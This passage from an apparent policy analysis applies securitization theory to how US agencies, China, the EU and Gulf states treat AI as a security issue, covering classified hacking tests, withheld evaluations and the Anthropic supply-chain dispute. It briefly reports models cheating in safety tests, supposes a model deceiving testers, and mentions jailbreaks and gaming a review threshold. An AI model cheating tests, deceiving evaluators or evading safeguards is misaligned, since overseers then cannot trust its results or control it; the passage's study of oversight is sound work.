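| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Objects to the extent of the Treasury's involvement |
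| Director of National Intelligence | Not mentioned | Leads the Super Intelligence Force |

### Security label or hacking skill

The order of events supports securitization theory. CAISI had been making testing agreements since 2024, but within about five weeks of the Mythos announcement, a White House official proposed giving much of the same work to an intelligence office. Mythos made hacking the capability that worried officials most, which strengthened the intelligence agencies' claim to lead.

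But the NSA also knows a great deal about hacking. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, as Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* reported. His argument rests on the agency's skill and would hold even if nobody had called AI a threat to the nation. The June order fits this explanation well, because it limits the NSA's decision to cyber capability. If the security label alone had shifted authority, Trump might also have let the NSA decide about biological and chemical weapons capabilities, which are equally a matter of security.

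Expertise explains other parts of the outcome less well. Setting the test score that triggers a review is partly a measurement problem, yet NIST is not on the list of officials to consult about it. Clayton's appointment is even harder to explain this way. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the intelligence director would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. His office has no special knowledge of consumer protection or jobs. This is the best evidence from the dispute that treating AI as a security issue gives security officials authority over matters outside their expertise.

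Trump may have chosen Clayton for his own qualities rather than his office. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term. His Senate confirmation hearing for director of national intelligence was only in July 2026, so he had little time to adopt an intelligence officer's outlook. The task force also planned to hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an unusual list for a body concerned only with security.

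The June order also fits poorly with the Copenhagen School, which expects an audience that accepts a threat to accept exceptional measures as well. Trump accepted that advanced AI raised security concerns but then signed a voluntary programme, and authority moved between agencies without an emergency. Bigo's work on European migration describes this better, because the officials he studied competed for the right to define threats, and the NSA's director can now decide which models count as threats. Classified tests would make those decisions hard for outsiders to dispute.

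### What each office claimed to be fit for

Agency mission explains the arguments made in May quite well. Fall described CAISI's work as measurement science, as one would expect from an office within NIST. National security officials stressed the need to see dangerous capabilities early. Bessent, who told the Economic Club of New York that he thought about AI every day at the Treasury, talked about the financial system. According to FedScoop, he also thought other industries could learn from banks because banks had the strongest cybersecurity departments.

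However, officials protecting their turf would have said much the same. One way to tell mission from turf is to check whether the two sides disagreed about the danger. In the published accounts, neither side suggested that Mythos was harmless or that its hacking ability was unimportant. They disagreed about who should run the tests, as the Air Force and the Navy did about nuclear bombers in 1948. That points to turf, although the officials may also have sincerely believed that their own agency would run the tests better.

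The agencies had also been working together for some time. While CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, it set up a task force to test AI models for national security risks, with experts from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. By May 2026 the task force had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It would probably not have kept growing if the agencies' missions had prevented them from agreeing on what to test.

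Cairncross's proposal does not look like a simple attempt to gain authority for his own office, because he wanted the new centre in someone else's. His small office could hardly have run a large testing centre, though, and he may have expected to influence the centre from the White House. But he could also plausibly have believed that the people who best understood foreign hackers should do the testing.

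### Why the Treasury led

Bessent's interest in AI came from his department's mission. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that he had been worrying about threats to payment systems and that models such as Mythos added to the pressure. That mission does not explain why the Treasury then became joint leader of the testing system and sole leader of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which is supposed to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes across the economy. CSIS points out that the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise are only consulted on the clearinghouse. The Treasury had not requested money for it in its fiscal 2027 budget.

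Securitization theory does not explain the Treasury's role either. Under the theory, one would expect the NSA or Homeland Security to take charge of a cyber threat, since they already have security powers and classified facilities. Treating the financial system as the referent object and Bessent as its defender would explain a programme to protect banks, but not one that covers all kinds of software.

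The people involved explain more, an account close to Allison's governmental-politics model. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent complained that Cairncross was moving too slowly, and that the two disagreed about who was responsible for what. By June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, but Bessent had allies in the White House, and companies saw him as a sober person to deal with. Sacks had stepped back from daily work at the White House, and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the administration's AI policy, was preparing to leave.

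The weakness of a rival agency, CISA, probably helped too. CISA would have been a natural place for the clearinghouse, but the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Those losses made it harder for CISA to argue that it was the best place for a large new programme.

### What the developers wanted

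CSIS concluded that AI developers rather than the federal government were shaping the national debate on AI and cybersecurity. OpenAI soon followed Anthropic with a similarly capable model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, which it also showed first to selected companies and agencies. The NSA could examine Mythos for itself, but most other officials learned about its dangers from Anthropic, its developer.

Warning that a model is too dangerous to sell to the public also advertises it, because the warning implies that the model is powerful. A limited release then introduces the model to organizations that may later become customers. The government is also a customer. In May, officials described a new contract with Anthropic that the White House hoped would be a template for other companies, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's rapid progress and the NSA's use of Mythos suggest that the warning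 was largely accurate, but officials needed that independent evidence because Anthropic benefited from being believed.

Developers had mixed interests in the government's response. Company sources told Axios in May that their companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". Opposition from technology executives helped stop the order that month. In the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

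Smaller developers had less influence. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those that release their models openly were worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. But the framework seems to leave out open models and less advanced systems, so these companies also avoid the review. Nobody yet knows whether the reviews will help the largest companies or just delay them.

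The June export directive showed that a developer has little control once officials accept its warning. In April, Anthropic had decided for itself who could use Mythos, but with the directive the government claimed part of that decision. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the company called the directive a "misunderstanding" and said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

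Other companies can also supply warnings, and can take a security concern about a business partner directly to a cabinet member. Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent shortly before or during the June dispute. It had good reasons to care about the models' safety, because its cloud service sold access to them and intelligence agencies used that service to run most of their classified AI. Amazon also develops competing models. It is unclear whether its complaint led to Lutnick's letter.

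### Dividing the work

Several people who followed the dispute thought neither side should have sole authority over testing. Uren argued that intelligence agencies should assess models where they have specialist knowledge but should not control the whole process, because AI affects far more than cybersecurity. The NSA, for example, is not the obvious agency to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Himes wanted both the Commerce Department and the spy agencies to have a role.

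Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar case after reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. In a letter to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, he praised the NSA's cyber expertise and asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd valued CAISI because leading developers trusted it and outside researchers could use its published work. He also liked its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which showed security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's systems.

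This division of labour makes sense for testing. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and can use classified information, while CAISI can develop methods that other laboratories can repeat. A civilian tester would also have no reason to keep a software flaw secret, whereas an intelligence agency might. If both examined the same model, each could catch some of what the other missed or chose not to report.

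It does not settle who decides when the two disagree. The NSA might find that a model falls just below the threshold, while CAISI believes the test underestimates what the model can do. Under the June order, the NSA's director would determine where the threshold lies without having to ask CAISI. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give a civilian-led body oversight of frontier AI, objects to that arrangement. Nolan quotes her as saying that the work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her proposal would still let the NSA supply expertise, but a civilian official would have to explain the final decision to Congress.

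## Which exceptional measures become acceptable, and whether they are justified

Governments that treat AI as a security issue ask for measures ranging from a reporting form for developers to a national programme to build AGI, and only some of these are exceptional. The Copenhagen School's definition does not specify which rules of politics are normal, but it is easier to test with three criteria. The criteria are whether a measure suspends a rule that would otherwise apply, avoids the review that a legislature, a court or the public would normally carry out, or withholds knowledge that the public would normally have. If officials justify a measure by a threat and it meets any of these criteria, it is exceptional in that respect.

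Which exceptional measures become acceptable, and whether they are justified, depends on what similar offices usually do, not on whether the measures are legal. Congress has passed laws that let officials skip ordinary steps when they see an urgent danger, so an official who uses one may be acting both lawfully and exceptionally.

Mandatory reporting need not be exceptional. American aircraft manufacturers must report certain defects to the Federal Aviation Administration within 24 hours of identifying them, and drug companies must report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days. Congress gave regulators these powers through ordinary legislation, companies can challenge the rules in court, and the public can search much of the data. A law that made AI developers report dangerous test results on the same terms would be ordinary politics, even if the results concerned biological weapons.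 The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order had similar content and is doubtful under the second question only because it relied on a defence statute.

| Measure | Suspends a normal rule? | Avoids normal review? | Closes off public knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports from aircraft and drug makers | No | No | Mostly not |
| Halt to CAISI's published evaluations | A custom, not a law | Unclear | Yes |
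| Unpublished framework for frontier models | Not formally | Largely | Yes |
| Designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk | Yes | At first | No |
| Manhattan-style programme for AGI | Only for delivery priorities | No, since Congress would decide | Depends on its design |

### The evaluations CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. The newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Trump had signed the order calling for classified tests of models' hacking ability a week before the newspaper's report. In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

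Senator Budd's objection was also based on national security. He thought CAISI's public findings on Chinese models kept businesses away from unsafe software. In his letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

CAISI has published some work since then. The newest items NIST lists from the centre explain how to test models and respond to incidents during training and testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring *uplift*, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Some test results also become public through CAISI's partner Scale, which published its chemistry benchmark in October, according to FedScoop. The halt therefore seems to cover the centre's own findings about particular models, such as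 its 1 May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not its work on methods.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the results and share them with the public. By that standard, withholding evaluations denies people knowledge they would normally have. The centre also has only $10 million a year, has lost staff and has no permanent leader, so it might have published less in any case. But a shortage of staff would not explain an instruction to stop publishing, and the centre still wrote guidance.

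### A framework that only participants can read

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details of its voluntary framework for frontier models only with participating companies. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

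The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents such as drafts. Classification is plausible for a document about classified tests. The exemption for internal documents is harder to apply to a finished policy that officials had already explained to companies. The government also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

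This secrecy leaves even the framework's scope uncertain. The June order set a threshold only for hacking ability, but officials told companies that the reviews would also check whether models could help make biological weapons, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times* article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework may therefore cover more than the order did, though only its participants can check this.

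In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the law and national security website Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system, in which developers need the government's approval in practice although no law requires it. He sets out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. The June order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Conner concludes that a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic would hardly feel free to refuse a request.

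Conner works for a progressive think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the programme as involuntary licensing in practice. There is strong evidence that OpenAI waited for approval but weaker evidence about why, since it may have shared the government's concern or wanted its goodwill. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent trigger for Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic's models was a report from Amazon about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The restrictions were not a response to the company refusing a review. Transformer complained that officials acted after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. That makes the system less predictable than licensing, because a licensing office normally tells applicants what they have to prove.

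Protect Democracy objects that the administration set up the framework without legal authority. A genuinely voluntary programme needs little authority, so this objection depends on Conner being right about the pressure. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that courts would quickly block an openly mandatory permit system unless Congress had authorized it. An informal system is harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest, and outsiders cannot read the terms. This difficulty is the main reason to say the framework avoids normal review.

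The legal basis for the June restriction is also disputed. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls export-control law a strained fit for it. The law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export, but the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count as release. The department could have put the models on its control list instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Commerce has since withdrawn the restriction, so a court may never rule on its legality.

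### Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"

In the Anthropic dispute, the government acted in public and named a supplier's conduct as the danger. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let his department use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for dangers such as spying and sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

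A dissatisfied customer would ordinarily end the contract. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department instead invoked a rarely used statute. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that judges, in an early order on the case, described the statute's urgent track as "truncated statutory procedures". The designation is therefore exceptional under the first question, whether or not it was lawful.

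Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act on the grounds that the company was essential to national security. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic and had denied Anthropic a hearing without showing that the matter was urgent. She also noted that the department was free to choose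 another supplier.

On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

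In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) had already argued, much as the majority did, that a supplier of essential military AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, objects that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure of their position.

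On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

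Hegseth thus avoided review only at the start, but security arguments also influenced the judges. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In securitization theory's terms, the court was an audience, and the war made it more willing to leave the measure in place.

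The government's later conduct is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent for a hearing. In July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, but within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for the time being. The NSA kept using Mythos throughout. This does not prove that Hegseth's concern was insincere, because an agency may need a tool from a company it distrusts.

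Part of the response to Anthropic has become a general rule. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a clause in the June national security memorandum that lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. The next dispute of this kind may therefore look like ordinary procurement.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

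In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would give orders for AI supplies its highest priority rating, which puts those orders ahead of a manufacturer's other business.

The commission's proposed Manhattan Project for AI would mostly rely on ordinary politics, although its name suggests emergency powers. Congress would debate the programme and vote on its budget. During the original Manhattan Project, only a handful of legislators knew what the money was for. The commission asked for that project's urgency without its secrecy. Aschenbrenner's essay, published five months earlier, had predicted a secret project. In November 2025, Trump also compared the Genesis Mission,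 an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science, to the Manhattan Project.

The purpose of the commission's programme could still make secrecy likely. A government that wants to build AGI before China has a reason to hide its progress, and the same classification rules would probably cover failures. If a model deceived its testers, researchers outside the programme might never learn about it, even if they were building something similar.

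### What secrecy costs and what it protects

Safety research depends on outsiders being able to repeat a test, because tests often go wrong, as AISI found when models cheated in its own tests. When a laboratory publishes its method, another team can look for such problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), no outside experts can catch mistakes in the NSA's standard, which is classified.

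Secrecy also changes what it means for an audience to accept a threat, because people who cannot see the evidence can only decide whether to trust the officials. After OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, the public knew that the government had requested the limit, but not what the model had done in government tests. Developers' own warnings cannot replace that evidence, since they also serve as advertisements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that this is a further reason for the government to be able to evaluate the models itself. But if the government keeps the results secret, only officials can use them to check the developers' warnings.

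One argument for secrecy is that publication can help attackers, and sometimes it does. People can learn to get past a model's safeguards from a report on how testers did it. Security researchers usually tell the maker about a software flaw first and publish after it is fixed, but the human body's vulnerability to a newly designed pathogen can't be fixed this way. Criminals could use even a simple ranking by hacking ability to choose a model. A developer that knew the exact threshold for government review could also train a model to score just below it.

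These dangers depend on the kind of information. A step-by-step method for evading safeguards is much more useful to an attacker than knowing that a model failed a test. AISI already makes this distinction when it withholds some details of its tests on dangerous science. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The extra check would take time and money. The centres would be more independent of AI developers than of the government, because they do not depend on developers for funding but work for the agencies whose tests they would check.

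### Whether security treatment can be right

Wæver usually preferred desecuritization because treating an issue as a security matter lets a few officials decide quickly and with less challenge. In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde regarded securitization as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics, but accepted that it may be unavoidable when a state faces an implacable aggressor. The unpublished framework is close to what worried Wæver, since officials and a few companies agreed on rules that legislators cannot read.

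Paul Roe argued in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* (2012) that this view exaggerates the difference between emergency and normal politics. Legislators can still scrutinize emergency measures, and treating an issue as a matter of security does not always turn some group of people into an enemy. The Anthropic litigation partly supports him. Within seven months, two courts had examined the designation, an exceptional measure, and published their reasons. They could do this because the designation was public and its obvious victim had the money to sue. Few of the people affected by CAISI's silence could show a court that it had harmed them.

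Rita Floyd favors neither securitization nor ordinary politics in general. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she adapts just war theory, an account of when war is morally permissible, to securitization. Her criteria cover how securitization begins, how officials carry it out and how it ends. A government that sticks to normal procedure while people die may also be acting wrongly.

### The publication halt under Floyd's criteria

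Floyd's definition of securitization requires a measure to be publicly tied to a threat. The White House has not publicly tied the halt to any threat, so applying her criteria means assuming that the reason for the halt was the hacking danger described in the June order.

Floyd first asks whether the threat is real and existential, meaning that it is sufficiently likely to destroy people, a political or social order, or something essential to that order. Mythos showed that the ability is real. An attack that shut down hospitals and power stations across a country might be grave enough, but a steady rise in fraud and data theft would not be, however expensive it became. CAISI's evaluations are part of the evidence that would help outsiders judge which is more likely, so the halt makes its own justification harder to check.

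She then asks whether the thing under threat deserves protection. Hospitals, water supplies and electricity networks clearly do, because people need them to live. An AI company's reputation would not justify emergency measures.

The officials must also sincerely intend to protect it. The halt came soon after the government decided to classify its hacking tests, which is consistent with a sincere motive. But some critics worry that officials could mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Without a stated reason for the halt or internal records, it is unclear whether the officials meet this criterion.

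Treating an issue as a security matter must be expected to do more good than harm, and it must be more likely to succeed than the alternatives. The halt meets both conditions poorly. It may deny attackers some information, but developers and private testers publish similar scores. Businesses lose independent comparisons of American and Chinese models, and researchers lose results they could have checked. The obvious alternative, publishing evaluations without the dangerous details, would protect nearly as much and do much less harm.

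Floyd's criteria for conduct require measures to address only the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect relevant human rights. The halt reportedly applied to evaluations of leading models generally, although a finding about weak safeguards or political censorship in a Chinese model reveals little about how to attack a power station. A rule limited to hacking methods would have done less harm. The halt most easily meets the rights criterion, because the government silenced its own office and left private researchers free to publish.

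Finally, security treatment must end once the threat has passed, and officials should say publicly that it has ended. No one has given an end date for the halt or a condition for lifting it. The danger from hacking models may last as long as people use software, so waiting for it to pass could mean never publishing again. An instruction that expired after six months unless officials renewed it with a public reason would come closer to Floyd's standard. Conner similarly wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict AI models themselves, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

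## Whether the account holds in China, the European Union and the Gulf states

The halt to CAISI's published evaluations looks exceptional because the American government is normally fairly open. The Copenhagen School developed its theory with such states in mind. A ruler who can already censor a website or jail a critic without consulting anyone has little need to declare an emergency. In such a country, researchers who look for suspended rules may find none, even if the state polices AI heavily.

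Researchers can still look for exceptions by comparing a measure with how the same officials handle similar matters, or with rules those officials have published. Comparing it with democratic practice would be less useful, since nearly everything the state does might then count as exceptional.

### Whom the Chinese leadership has to persuade

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) applied securitization theory to official Chinese statements about AI. The securitizing actor is the central government, and its audiences are local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. None of these groups can veto the central government's decisions, but it needs their work. Local governments pay for industrial parks, companies build the models, and researchers decide which subjects to study.

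According to Zeng, China's central government treats AI as a security matter in order to mobilize these groups. Their acceptance of the threat leads them to put in effort, but the government could have acted without that acceptance. In France in 2015, by contrast, acceptance gave the government permission to act. The theory still applies to China, but there "audience" means the people whose cooperation the leaders need.

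China's local governments seem to have accepted only part of Beijing's message about AI. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley 2025) describes how the central government stressed national security and competitiveness in its 2017 AI plan and told local governments to "forcefully develop new AI industries". Local officials built the industries, but they put AI's economic potential ahead of security and defence. Beijing then took closer control. Bartley dates this change from 2022, although one of the two documents he cites for it is from 2021. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticized local governments for "reckless investment". Because Beijing can give orders when persuasion fails, the audience's acceptance matters less than it does in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

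Zeng warned that securitization could damage China's own aims by making its AI industry nationalistic and inward-looking. Bartley thinks the policy is "proving effective", but his main example suggests otherwise. China planned to make 70% of the semiconductors it uses by 2025, and estimates for 2024 put the share at about 30%.

Chinese AI models have done better than Chinese chips. Raschka estimates that the best are only a few months behind the leading public models. Chinese companies that let anyone download their models are also hardly inward-looking. Both points are some evidence against Zeng's warning. But nobody knows how the industry would have developed without the security language, and American export bans restricted its supply of chips regardless of what Beijing said about AI.

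In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain Chinese AI policy without securitization theory. They argue that since 2017 the policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China's leaders saw the country's technological and economic position. If they are right, the treatment of AI as a security issue can weaken as well as strengthen. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) describes all Chinese science and technology policy since 2012 as "comprehensive securitization". Because that label applies to the whole period, it can't explain why the rules for AI changed within it.

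The rules on chatbots are the clearest Chinese case of AI being framed as a threat. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders worry about losing ground to the United States and about the security of the Party's ideology and rule. The government responded by regulating generative AI to preserve domestic stability. Chinese authorities had already censored the internet for more than two decades, so by their own standards they were applying an old policy to a new product, though a European might consider official control over a chatbot's answers exceptional.

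On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, a report by the news outlet ifeng. In a democracy, such an announcement would suggest that AI was moving towards ordinary politics, because legislators would debate the rules. It suggests less in China, where, as Bartley notes, the law already treats everything from culture to the deep sea as a matter of national security. The details of the legislation will be better evidence, especially whether companies can appeal against a regulator's decision and whether the regulator must publish its reasons. Given that month's *Qiushi* essay, the standards might be meant to prevent loss of control of AI systems, but they might equally be meant to keep the systems' output politically acceptable.

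### Security reasoning in a market regulator

The European Union's institutions have wide powers over products but very few over armies or spies. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation*, examined how such institutions deal with a technology that also has military uses. Other scholars had observed that European governments increasingly pursue security through regulation, because private companies own much of the technology involved. Mügge argued that security concerns also shape regulation, and that "there also is more security in regulation".

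Officials have two reasons to apply security considerations to products that they would otherwise judge mainly by their effects on consumers and trade. First, governments want to use some technologies as security tools. In April 2021, for example, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would ban most facial recognition in public spaces but make exceptions for law enforcement. Second, other technologies create weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, so regulators require companies that run large computer systems to secure them.

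Mügge expected the largest effects to be international. The EU had presented its approach to AI as "human-centric", in contrast to American permissiveness and Chinese state surveillance. American strategists wanted it to join an alliance against China instead. If the EU did so, it would align its rules with Washington's and share less technology with other countries. It would also be less free to use access to its large market to win concessions on other subjects, because it would have to decide access on security grounds. Writing in 2022, Mügge considered the outcome undecided.

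He also used "securitization" in a deliberately loose sense, in which an issue is securitized to the extent that people see it as a threat, a weakness or a security tool, even if nobody claims that survival is at stake. The EU has partly securitized AI by that definition, but has hardly begun to by the one in the 1998 book.

The Commission left military AI out of its 2021 proposal. The final AI Act of 2024 goes further and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, so the Act applies when the police use facial recognition to find a burglar but not when an intelligence service uses the same system to follow a suspected spy. In the second case, the national government decides what supervision is needed.

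Classifying a use of AI as national security changes which rules apply to it, which gives governments a reason to use the label broadly. The EU's Court of Justice set some limits in a 2020 case about phone and internet records, when it held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties imposed on telecoms companies, and it is unclear how far the reasoning extends to an intelligence service's own software.

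The exclusion exempts security services from rules that would otherwise bind them, but legislators debated it in public and wrote it into an ordinary law, so it is not very exceptional. It also does little to keep security arguments out of market regulation. Mügge concluded that the Commission's attempt to do so had failed by 2022, because the same AI can serve civilians and soldiers.

### Surveillance without an emergency in the Gulf

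Governments in the Gulf states treat AI as a security matter while they build new infrastructure and plan to modernize their economies. *Securitising AI* (Seloom, 2025) examines national strategies, surveillance systems and the management of very large public events in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Governments there use AI to control people and to present themselves as modern, which strengthens their claim to rule. Seloom calls the result "routine exceptionality", in which exceptional measures become part of everyday administration. This fits the Paris School well because it involves equipment and daily practice, and hardly any speeches about survival.

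Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* describes how the city of Riyadh has put more than 1,600 AI-powered cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", a category the state defines. It also describes Dubai's Oyoon system, which uses AI to analyse camera footage and has malls and hotel chains as partners. Shoppers in Dubai probably see the cameras as part of a well-run mall rather than as an emergency measure.

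Researchers can also compare these governments' conduct with the rules they have published. In 2023 the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) issued ethics principles that generally prohibit the use of AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance programs". But the principles are not legally binding, and SDAIA has no power to enforce them. The Riyadh cameras may therefore conflict with the government's own principles without breaking any law, and a researcher who looked only for suspended laws would miss that conflict.

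Arab Center Washington DC also reports that the Gulf states' AI ethics frameworks exempt security uses. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion, but an exempt European intelligence service is still subject to national courts, a parliament and human rights law, though these are often imperfect. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the Arab Center found no real accountability for the state. It adds that migrant workers, who make up 88 percent of the UAE's residents, would probably suffer most from facial recognition errors and have the least chance of redress. They are not an audience in securitization theory's sense, because the government does not need their consent.

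It is debatable whether these governments have securitized AI, because they use it as a defence against the supposed threats of crime, terrorism and dissent. In 2024 the UAE charged the human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor and 52 others over a "clandestine terrorist organization", using emails and WhatsApp messages as evidence against Mansoor. He received 15 years on top of an earlier ten-year sentence. The prosecution closely resembles a traditional securitizing move because it named an enemy and claimed to defend the state, but it did not require AI. Gulf governments may have securitized dissent first and then added AI to their system of control. Mügge's loose definition includes security tools, so it would still count this as securitization of AI, whereas the Copenhagen School would trace the cameras back to earlier claims about terrorism.

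DW's *Middle East* (2026) predicts that authoritarian governments in the region could be among the first to use AI forecasts to prevent protests. If police routinely acted on such forecasts without a declared emergency, that would be much stronger evidence for Seloom's argument than cameras in a park.

### Counting the words around "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang compared official texts from China, the EU and the United States from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They concluded that the three governments use similar language about AI safety but regulate different things, and that this is why attempts to coordinate their rules fail.

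Their software moved a window of 15 terms along each set of texts, one term at a time, and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To measure how closely two terms are associated, they compared the share of windows that contain both, P(x, y), with the share expected by chance, P(x) × P(y):

NPMI = log₂ [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 if two terms only appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often. For example, if "safety" is in 10% of the windows and "health" is in 5%, both would appear in 0.5% of them by chance. If both actually appear in 2.5%, the score is about 0.44.

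Guo and Zhang then drew a network for each jurisdiction, linking associated terms. *Degree centrality* is the share of the other terms that a term is linked to, and they took a high score as a sign of what a government sees as the problem. *Eigenvector centrality* counts links to well-connected terms more heavily, and they took it as a sign of how the government acts on the problem.

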